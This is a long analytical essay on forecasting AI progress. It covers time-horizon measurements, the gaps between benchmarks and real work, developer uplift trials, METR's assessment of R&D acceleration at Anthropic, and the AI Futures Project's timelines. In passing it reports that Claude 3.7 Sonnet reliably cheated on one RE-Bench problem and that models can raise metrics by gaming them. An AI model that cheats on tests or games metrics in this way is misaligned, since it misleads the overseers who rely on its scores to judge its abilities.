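The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and had hardly grown since March, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. METR's benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6 to 4.3 months, depending on the estimate, so the horizon gap at 50% success grew by about 20% to 50% over the seven months. At 80% success, the gap more than doubled, assuming the benchmark's 80% horizon grew as fast as its 50% horizon.

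The 80% horizon is a poor basis for claims about a trend here, because the agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. If they had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents would have been worse. OpenAI's results on shorter tasks would give a better estimate than extending a line from two points.

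The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison are also uncertain, because Naam reconstructed them from models' ECI scores instead of measuring success on long tasks. METR's 50% horizons have usually been four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours. The 50% horizon reported for METR's November update was only about 40 hours, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably about three times too high. The ratio of 33 is more plausible, because multiplying it by 12 minutes gives an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours, which implies a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours.

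The two horizons may measure different people's time, which could explain much of the remaining gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI estimates how long its own experienced researchers would take, adjusting for this difference alone could reduce a ratio of 33 to between two and seven. That would be close to Greenblatt's impression that horizons on random tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If OpenAI's estimates are for a newcomer, this adjustment does not apply.

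Tasks that count as failures whatever the agent does also shorten the internal horizon. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, or abandon a task halfway through. If 15% of logged tasks were like this, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, this would make the 80% horizon five times shorter and the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. A classifier that wrongly rejects 15% of good work would have the same effect. METR's tasks have fewer problems of this kind because somebody has usually completed them.

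Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do unaided on ordinary research work, but the size of the gap is very uncertain, and there is only weak evidence that it is growing quickly. Anthropic's data suggest much faster progress on at least some messy work. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. With a slope of 0.6, that rise equals about 3.7 doublings of the time horizon, which is faster than METR's trend. But Anthropic's staff may also have changed what they asked Claude to do.

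### How delegation changes the success rate

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Agents' success rate was 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference code, so moving 43% of delegated tasks from inference code to monitoring would raise the average by 23 percentage points without any improvement in the models. This would match the whole increase on two-to-four-hour tasks. A shift that large within one time band seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the increase.

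Changes in what people delegate can also hide progress. As people come to trust agents, they may hand over harder tasks that would take a person just as long. Suppose agents succeed on 40% of routine tasks and 10% of open-ended ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 25%. A year later, agents succeed on 60% and 20%, but four-fifths of the delegated tasks are now open-ended. The overall rate is only 28%, although success has risen by half on routine tasks and doubled on open-ended ones.

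Both effects may have occurred at OpenAI. Its September report describes researchers delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. It also describes them delegating more monitoring, which agents do well and which would tend to raise the rate. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a human removes some of the distortion. OpenAI could remove more by publishing the success rate for each kind of work within each time band, then averaging those rates every month using March's mix of tasks as the weights. It could also give a sample of March's tasks to October's models, though the sample would then be a benchmark and would gradually become outdated.

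According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because it covers all of the company's research, tasks that nobody gives to Claude should lower the share, whereas OpenAI's success rate leaves them out. The share can still change if the company takes on different work or a newer version of Claude rates the same work differently.

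Companies also publish measures of activity, which are easier to collect. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, but an agent may run for hours and produce nothing useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

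Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, show that some of the gain from AI coding tools can be lost in review. They analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries, and used the different dates at which firms adopted AI to estimate its effects. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. This fits METR's finding that maintainers reject many changes that pass their tests.

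### Trials of developers with and without AI

A controlled trial avoids some of these problems by randomizing when people may use AI. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. METR (2026) reports that from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

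The developers had expected AI to make them faster, which is one reason to be careful with surveys. In one survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report and considered the results weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also cited its own research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

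METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

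Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks that developers submit and 60% on the tasks they withhold. If the withheld tasks make up a quarter of their work, AI saves 18% overall, but the trial's estimate would still be 4%, however many developers METR recruited. As AI improves, developers have more reason to withhold tasks, so the measured time savings could stay flat while the true savings grow.

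*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to estimate how much speed-up the selection could hide. Using values chosen to favour large speed-ups, the analysis estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% for METR's data as a whole. This gives a useful indication for ordinary tasks and developers in late 2025, but a reanalysis can't recover data on the tasks that developers kept out of the study.

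Agents also make task times harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to report how long each task took. Some also said their finished work differed in quality with and without AI, for example in the code itself or the number of tests they wrote, so the two sets of times aren't fully comparable. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its trials can't show by how much.

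### Comparing two AI models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR no longer asked anyone to work without AI. It randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast.

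Everyone gets the same task, so participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. They also have less reason to drop out, because both groups get a capable model. METR could repeat the comparison whenever an important model appears. If the next model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, it would be about 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6, and the results would begin to form a trend.

Such a chain would have to be short or use many participants, because errors accumulate. If each comparison could be wrong by a factor of 1.3 and the errors were independent, four comparisons together could be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. The result also can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. METR had to choose a task whose success was easy to test, in this case by a program's running time. The trial therefore has a fixed criterion but no longer covers the developers' ordinary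 work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluator can ask whether a whole company is making faster progress, instead of timing individuals. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

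Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the estimate is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

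The estimate also depends on whether it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That is much harder to argue when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders who plot only public models may therefore miss a change for several months.

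METR also had to judge what caused the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the rise, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. This part of the assessment relies much more on judgement than the benchmark trend does, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved this year without AI.

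Readers can't fully check that judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to say which ones depended on redacted evidence. It notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

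The assessment covers a real company's research, but its estimate of how fast models are improving comes from well-specified tasks. It is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on such tasks, and much weaker evidence about their judgement or choice of research questions.

### Why one assessment doesn't give a trend

An expert's judgement can still change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster is waiting for an advance that would have taken six years at Anthropic's old rate of progress. If the rate has now doubled and stays there, the wait is three years. If it rises to three times the old rate in the second year and four times in the third, the wait is two and a quarter years. If it falls back to the old rate after one year, the wait is five years.

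METR's estimate of two is compatible with all three forecasts. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which makes the last forecast less likely, but this is another expert judgement, not a measurement of the trend. To measure how the acceleration is changing, METR would need to repeat the assessment using the same method. Even then, an estimate of three next year would not clearly show an increase, because METR already considers three plausible.

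METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it can be to compare expert judgements made at different times. In May 2026, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In November, it called the risk from the models of mid-July low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR was more worried the second time, but it had also seen far more private data by then, so the change reflects some mixture of better models and better evidence.

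In a future assessment, METR could reduce this problem by having its evaluators judge the 2026 evidence again alongside the new evidence. If they rated the old evidence differently, METR would know that its standard had changed and could adjust the comparison. Because of the redactions, only people with access to Anthropic's private data could re-judge the 2026 evidence.

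## What can be inferred about work nobody has scored?

No benchmark shows a trend in business strategy, negotiation or managing people, so a forecaster has to assume how AI's progress on such work relates to its progress on scored work. One possible assumption is a constant lag, where AI improves equally fast at unscored work but from a lower level. Another is slower growth, where AI keeps improving at unscored work but the gap between the two widens. A third is levelling off, where AI improves at unscored work for a while and then stops at a ceiling.

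### The delay under each assumption

Let *G* be the horizon gap, in this case the benchmark time horizon divided by the time horizon on unscored work, and let *D* be the benchmark's doubling time. Before AI can do unscored work as well as it does benchmark tasks today, its horizon on that work has to grow by a factor of *G*, which takes log₂ *G* doublings. With a constant lag, each doubling takes *D*, so the delay is

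*D* × log₂ *G*.

Nobody knows *G* for unscored work, but the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal records can serve as an example. That gap is just over five doublings, so the delay is about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling, the latest figure from Kinniment and colleagues, and about 35 months at the older rate of seven months. If differences in how people were timed inflate the gap, and it is really twofold to sevenfold, the delay at the faster rate is only 4 to 10 months.

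The formula also converts a lag into a gap. Todd thinks AI is a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. A lag of 24 months implies a gap of about 100 at the faster rate and 11 at the slower one.

Now suppose that the horizon on unscored work doubles only every 12 months. It then needs about 60 months to reach today's benchmark level. After one year, the benchmark horizon has grown tenfold and the other horizon has only doubled, so the gap has widened from 33 to about 166. The delay also gets longer for more ambitious targets. If *U* is the slower doubling time, *h* the present benchmark horizon and *H* the target, unscored work reaches the target later than benchmark work by

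*U* × log₂ *G* + (*U* − *D*) × log₂(*H* / *h*).

For a target three doublings above today's benchmark horizon, that is about 86 months.

Suppose the horizon on unscored work at first doubles about every four months, then levels off along an S-shaped curve as it approaches ten times its present length. It would never reach today's benchmark level, which is 33 times the present horizon on unscored work.

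| Assumption | Gap now | Gap after one year | Gap after two years | Time to reach today's benchmark level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | 33 | 33 | 33 | 18 months |
| Slower growth | 33 | 166 | 840 | 60 months |
| Levelling off | 33 | 63 | 365 | Never |

Today's gap is the same in every row, so we can't tell from a single measurement which assumption is right. A gap of 33 could have stayed constant for years, or the two horizons could have been equal 26 months ago, at the rates in the slower-growth example. Much of the evidence on judgement consists of single measurements, including METR's finding, reported by Newsroom America, that its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

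All three assumptions have supporters. Nielsen (2026), in *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, assumes a constant lag in the design and testing of user interfaces. He thinks AI improves as quickly at the hard-to-verify parts of this work as at the easy-to-verify parts, but starts later. He expects AI to run whole studies in 2028, predict usability problems in 2029 and do all checkable work by 2030. But he gives no date for deciding what is worth doing or for getting a team to agree, and expects people to keep those jobs. His forecast for the work that is hardest to check is therefore closer to one of levelling off.

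In spring 2025, Thomas Kwa of METR guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks and every seven months on more realistic ones. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons would roughly triple every year.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize but essential. He points to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code. They still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. This is reasonable evidence that automating tasks doesn't automate a whole job, but the prediction is hard to test, because if AI took over some of the work between tasks, one could always say that people had learned to specify it.

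### Benchmarks and gaps

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) accompanied AI 2027, a scenario about the rapid automation of AI research. It tried to predict when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods, benchmarks and gaps, predicts when AI will saturate a benchmark and then adds an unusually explicit estimate of the time needed to get from there to real work.

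The benchmark was RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems that METR included in its original tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems, dropping one because models could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached that level in 2026.

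They then defined a series of milestones, each harder than the one before. For each milestone, they and forecasters from a company called FutureSearch estimated how many more months AI would need at the 2024 rate of progress. These are their median estimates:

| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
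| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Working faster and more cheaply than people | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland and Jurkovic write that they had better data for time horizons and for cost and speed than for the other gaps, which they estimated "much less rigorously". Nearly all of the disagreement between the forecasters came from the gaps that nobody had measured. Their medians for the two gaps with better data add up to 25, 22 and 26 months, and their medians for the other five add up to 18, 11 and 48 months.

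The third row concerns verifiability. Lifland's 80% interval for it ran from 0.8 to 45 months. The estimate came from comparing RE-Bench scores with and without a procedure that makes several attempts and keeps the best. Without a score, an agent can't tell which attempt is best, so the comparison shows part of what it loses when it has no test. But because every RE-Bench problem has a clear goal and a scoring function, the comparison can't show how well an agent works out what a vague request means.

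The method expresses each gap in months of progress, so it assumes a constant lag. The simulation then shortens the calendar time as AI speeds up research. The wide intervals allow for very long lags, but the method does not separately model the possibility that a skill stops improving. In May 2025, after receiving feedback, Lifland moved the method's median from 2028 to 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2095.

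The other method extended METR's time horizon trend, so it needed a horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work timed with the best people, but required ten years on METR's tasks with METR's way of timing people. This 20-fold horizon gap adds about 19 months to the forecast at the 4.5-month doubling time they used. Jurkovic required only 1.5 months on METR's tasks, more than six doublings below Lifland's ten years. Two people who agreed about METR's trend could therefore still differ by about 28 months because they chose different required horizons, which neither could measure.

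### What the AI Futures Project uses now

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, kept the time horizon in its next forecasting model, which predicted when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, the group was looking for alternatives to the time horizon method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call serviceable but with "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They now preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor *u* by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They estimate how quickly *u* − 1 doubles and extend that trend. For example, if engineers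 work 1.5 times as fast with AI and *u* − 1 doubles every six months, they will work nine times as fast after two years.

Uplift comes from real work, so a forecaster who uses it no longer has to guess how far benchmarks are from real work. But the available estimates of uplift vary enormously. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times by reacting with emoji to polls on Slack. Tadepalli calculates that even a speed-up of seven would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. A survey of OpenAI's researchers implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, though it asked about the advantage over an older model, GPT-5.2. For speed-ups of 12 and 1.3, the values of *u* − 1 are 11 and 0.3, more than five doublings apart. A horizon gap of 33 is also about five doublings,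 so using uplift introduces about as much uncertainty as it was meant to remove.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the group shortened its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now mainly forecast the "superhuman AI researcher". At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the best human researchers without AI. All the update's authors think this will likely happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They used several methods:

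| What the method extends | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent rate of improvement in research taste, as a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up that comes with each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

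The simulations in the last row come from the group's existing model. Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimate to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and they discard every simulated future in which that isn't true in November 2026. This removes nearly all of the simulations, since the probability of such a speed-up was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. In the typical remaining future, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September.

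So the model estimates research taste from the speed of progress. If something else caused part of the speed-up, its estimate is too high. Tadepalli suggests the cause could be additional computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as the earlier trend would predict, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt. Tadepalli also thinks such an increase in computing power is likely, because more productive researchers can make better use of more experiments.

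Estimates of the speed of progress also come mostly from scored work. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic's version of the ECI consists mainly of tests with clear goals and checkable results. On that index, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29. The February 2027 forecast is therefore based on scores from checkable tests and METR's guess about how much AI contributed, but it concerns a skill that those tests don't cover. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had been so far off, but reached no strong conclusions.

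They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform the top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR examined only AI research. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI may automate AI research but think other fields will lack the necessary data, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes a similar leap from AI research to all other work. After considering what AI's progress in verifiable domains implied for AI research, Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Todd suggests a possible mechanism. Finding a more efficient learning algorithm is probably a verifiable task, and such an algorithm could then learn hard-to-check work from much less feedback. If so, progress on unscored work could suddenly speed up, whatever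 its past trend. This is a serious possibility, but a measured trend provides little evidence about a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of these updates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

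### One skill that improves more slowly

A forecaster can see how much an assumption matters by changing it and nothing else in the model. Ron Bodkin did this in *AI Takeoff* (2026) with a model derived from the AI Futures Project's November update.

Bodkin divides AI research into three steps. Researchers first run small experiments, then repeat the best result at full scale, where only part of the improvement survives. Bodkin calls the surviving part *transfer*. Finally, the improvement has to make the AI more useful in practice, which depends on *validity*, or how well the researchers' metric reflects what they want.

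Suppose a small experiment improves a metric by 10%, 60% of that gain survives at full scale, and half of what survives is real improvement. The real improvement is then 3%. If all of the gain survived at full scale but half of it were still not real, the real improvement would be 5%. A skill that improves slowly can therefore limit the whole process.

AI can practise transfer, because each full-scale run shows whether a small result held up. Validity is harder to practise, because the benefits may appear only in use and a model can raise a metric by gaming it. Bodkin cites the writer Tom Reed, who argues that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy.

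In the AI Futures model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If skill follows a bell curve, that is roughly the distance between a median researcher and the best of a thousand. Bodkin keeps this rate for transfer but lowers it to 0.5 standard deviations for validity, so covering the same distance would take about six years at the 2025 pace. This change alone moves the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

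The delay is only 20 months, although validity improves six times more slowly. One reason is that overall progress speeds up in the model, so progress that would take a year at the 2025 pace takes less and less time. Slower growth in one skill therefore need not produce the five-year delay of the simple example above. But the model has no ceiling, so it can't show what would happen if validity levelled off.

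No benchmark measures validity, so both 3 and 0.5 are assumptions. TasteVal comes closest to measuring a skill in this chain, but it takes the score as given, and validity is about whether the score was worth improving. A forecaster who accepts the rest of the model still has to choose between 2027 and 2029 without data on validity, which determines the choice.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

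Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, proposed an alternative to extrapolating scores when AI can't do a task at all. A forecaster considers how hard the task is for any learning system, how much training data exists, and how many resources it takes to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

Erdil gives good examples of extrapolation going wrong. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at problems whose criteria for success are measurable and easy to evaluate, because a programmer would have to write the procedure for solving them. Language models have since learned many tasks without anyone writing the procedure. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 list of AI's important abilities didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Anyone who extrapolated from the abilities on that list would have missed those that mattered most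 nine years later.

His own estimate starts from the human brain, which shows that a learning system can do these tasks. He puts the brain's computing speed at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so learning to do a job takes at most 10²⁴ operations. AI companies already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack an algorithm that learns as well as the brain.

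Evolution found an algorithm for human-level intelligence using at most 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil estimates that AI researchers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far and will increase the total about a thousandfold by 2030. He assumes that researchers are equally likely to find the algorithm during each tenfold increase up to 10⁴⁵. Starting from 10³⁰, the thousandfold increase covers three of the remaining 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance. Starting from 10²⁶, it covers three of 19, which gives 16%. Erdil halves the 20% because the model may be wrong, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considers this too low, since companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

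The existence of the human brain counts against a permanent ceiling on what AI can learn. If people can learn business strategy, nothing in principle stops a machine from learning it. But this argument doesn't rule out a ceiling that lasts 20 years, which would matter just as much to most forecasts.

Erdil's method can put tasks in a plausible order without scores, but it needs measurements to predict dates. The cancellations job has little public data, and each attempt takes six months to evaluate, so the method predicts that AI will learn it later than coding. To estimate how much later, a forecaster has to know how long AI took to learn other tasks with scarce data and slow feedback, and somebody must have scored those tasks. Without those scores, a forecaster can't use the method to work out whether AI will learn strategy two years after coding or 15. Erdil also relies on a judgement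 about performance when he infers that current algorithms are worse than the brain from the fact that AI isn't yet superhuman at most things.

### The case for extending the trend, and the case against

When researchers measured several kinds of work, the results mostly supported a constant lag. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Computer use was far behind software in 2025 but improved at a similar rate, and AI gained as many percentage points on the messier half of METR's short tasks as on the cleaner half. In OpenAI's records of real research tasks, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than on benchmarks.

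Todd adds evidence from spending on AI's work. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and books that are more than a quarter AI-generated now bring in about 10% of book revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. Sales don't measure quality, and AI makes it cheap to publish a lot of books. Still, these figures don't depend on benchmarks, and they show no sign of leveling off so far.

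The main objection is that people didn't choose at random which work to score. For example, AI might be improving quickly at 70 of 100 kinds of work and slowly at the other 30. Designers prefer tasks that AI will soon be able to do, so they might build benchmarks for 80% of the 70 and 10% of the 30.

| | Fast | Slow | Share that is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 56 | 3 | 5% |
| Unscored | 14 | 27 | 66% |

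A forecaster who looked at the 59 benchmarks would find rapid progress on almost all of them, but would be wrong about two-thirds of the remaining work. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't help if designers chose them the same way. Training on the same automatic checks makes the problem worse.

What can be inferred about unscored work depends on why it has no score. Some government work is missing from benchmarks mainly because designers follow the conventions of computer science. That gives no reason to expect AI to learn it slowly, so a constant lag behind scored work is a sensible guess. Other work, such as choosing a company's strategy, is missing because its results take years to appear. The delay also makes the work hard to train on, so slower improvement is more likely. A forecaster who applies one lag to all unscored work will probably underestimate AI progress on the first kind and overestimate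 it on the second.

Choosing experiments is the best-measured judgement skill, but the results don't settle whether to expect a constant lag or slower growth. In Sherburn's runs, efficiency at choosing experiments doubled every 3.0 months, which could support a constant lag, while final scores doubled every 14.6 months, which could support slower growth. Neither measure uses the same units as METR's.

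### Observations that would separate the assumptions

Forecasters need to measure the same gap more than once to choose between the assumptions. If the lag is constant, the gap stays the same. In the slower-growth example, the gap grows fivefold every year. In the levelling-off example, it grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 5.8-fold in the second. Telling slower growth from levelling off therefore takes at least three measurements.

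Measurement error determines how long it takes to detect a change in the gap. If each estimate of the gap could be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the change between two estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. A gap that grew fivefold in a year would exceed that error within the year. If real work doubled every five months and benchmarks every 3.6 months, the gap would take about 18 months to grow by a factor of 2.7. A shorter comparison would be inconclusive.

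OpenAI already collects this kind of data on real research. If it kept the mix of tasks constant, a few more reports could show whether the gap is growing, though not for strategic decisions, which researchers rarely delegate.

For those decisions, a larger version of *TASTE* could track how well models judge research proposals. *TASTE* had researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and the larger version could do the same with new proposals each year. If the scores of several generations of models stayed well below the human level while their coding continued to improve, that would be evidence that their research judgement was levelling off. Steady gains would be harder to interpret, because developers might have trained the models on similar judgements.

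AI companies could also test Bodkin's assumption about validity. They regularly adopt changes to their models because an internal metric improved. For each change that an AI proposed, a company could record the expected benefit and check six months later whether users got better results. If the share of gains that held up grew with each generation of models, validity would be improving, and after two or three years forecasters could replace the choice between 0.5 and 3 with an estimate.

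## Can forecasts about hard-to-define outcomes be scored?

A forecast needs a success criterion, just as a benchmark task does. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will do good research by 2030, someone has to decide in 2030 whether it did, which forecasters call resolving the question. If nobody can resolve it, nobody can tell whether the forecaster was right or how far to trust their next forecast.

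### Making a question resolvable

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives instructions for writing forecasting questions. One requirement is that people can find "a source of truth" that settles whether the answer is yes or no. "Will AI do good research?" has no such source, but a question writer can make it steadily easier to settle:

| Question | What settles it | What it leaves out |
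|---|---|---|
| Will AI do good research? | Nothing | |
| Will AI do good research on AI by the end of 2030? | Nothing, because people disagree about "good" | Other fields and later years |
| Will most members of a named panel say in 2030 that AI does AI research as well as a professional? | The panel's vote | The possibility that the panel is wrong |
| Will a leading conference accept a paper produced entirely by AI by the end of 2030? | The conference's decision | Whether the paper mattered, and how many attempts failed |
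| Will a model solve a third of the problems on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030? | A program | Choosing a research problem and interpreting results |

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve forecasts, used a question like the last one when it surveyed experts about automated AI research in late 2025. It asked them to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Coding is a large part of AI research, so the score is a reasonable proxy, but a model could get a high score without any research taste.

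When outcomes are hard to define, forecasters face a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A rigorous question has an answer that everyone will accept, and a relevant one bears on a decision. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* points out that rigorous questions are not always relevant to the decision at hand. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for running forecasting tournaments, is chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute describes the early research by Tetlock and others as setting a rigorous standard for accuracy, and its own newer work as applying that standard to practical problems. Some questions are both rigorous and relevant, such as the level of employment in 2030, which matters to governments and will be settled by official statistics.

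### Rewarding honest probabilities

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns each probability into a score. Tournaments often use the Brier score, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). For a yes-or-no question, one version of this score is the penalty (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For someone who believes an event has a 70% chance, the expected Brier penalties are:

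- Reporting 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- Reporting 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

The honest forecaster expects a lower penalty than the exaggerator. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between *p* and *o*, the honest forecaster would expect 0.42 and the exaggerator 0.30. A proper rule therefore removes the reason to exaggerate, but it works equally well whether or not anyone needs the answer to the question.

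### How forecasts of measured quantities have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. That looked too low within weeks, when METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra's forecast was already higher than the long-run trend, which would have given slightly less than 20 hours, but probably not high enough.

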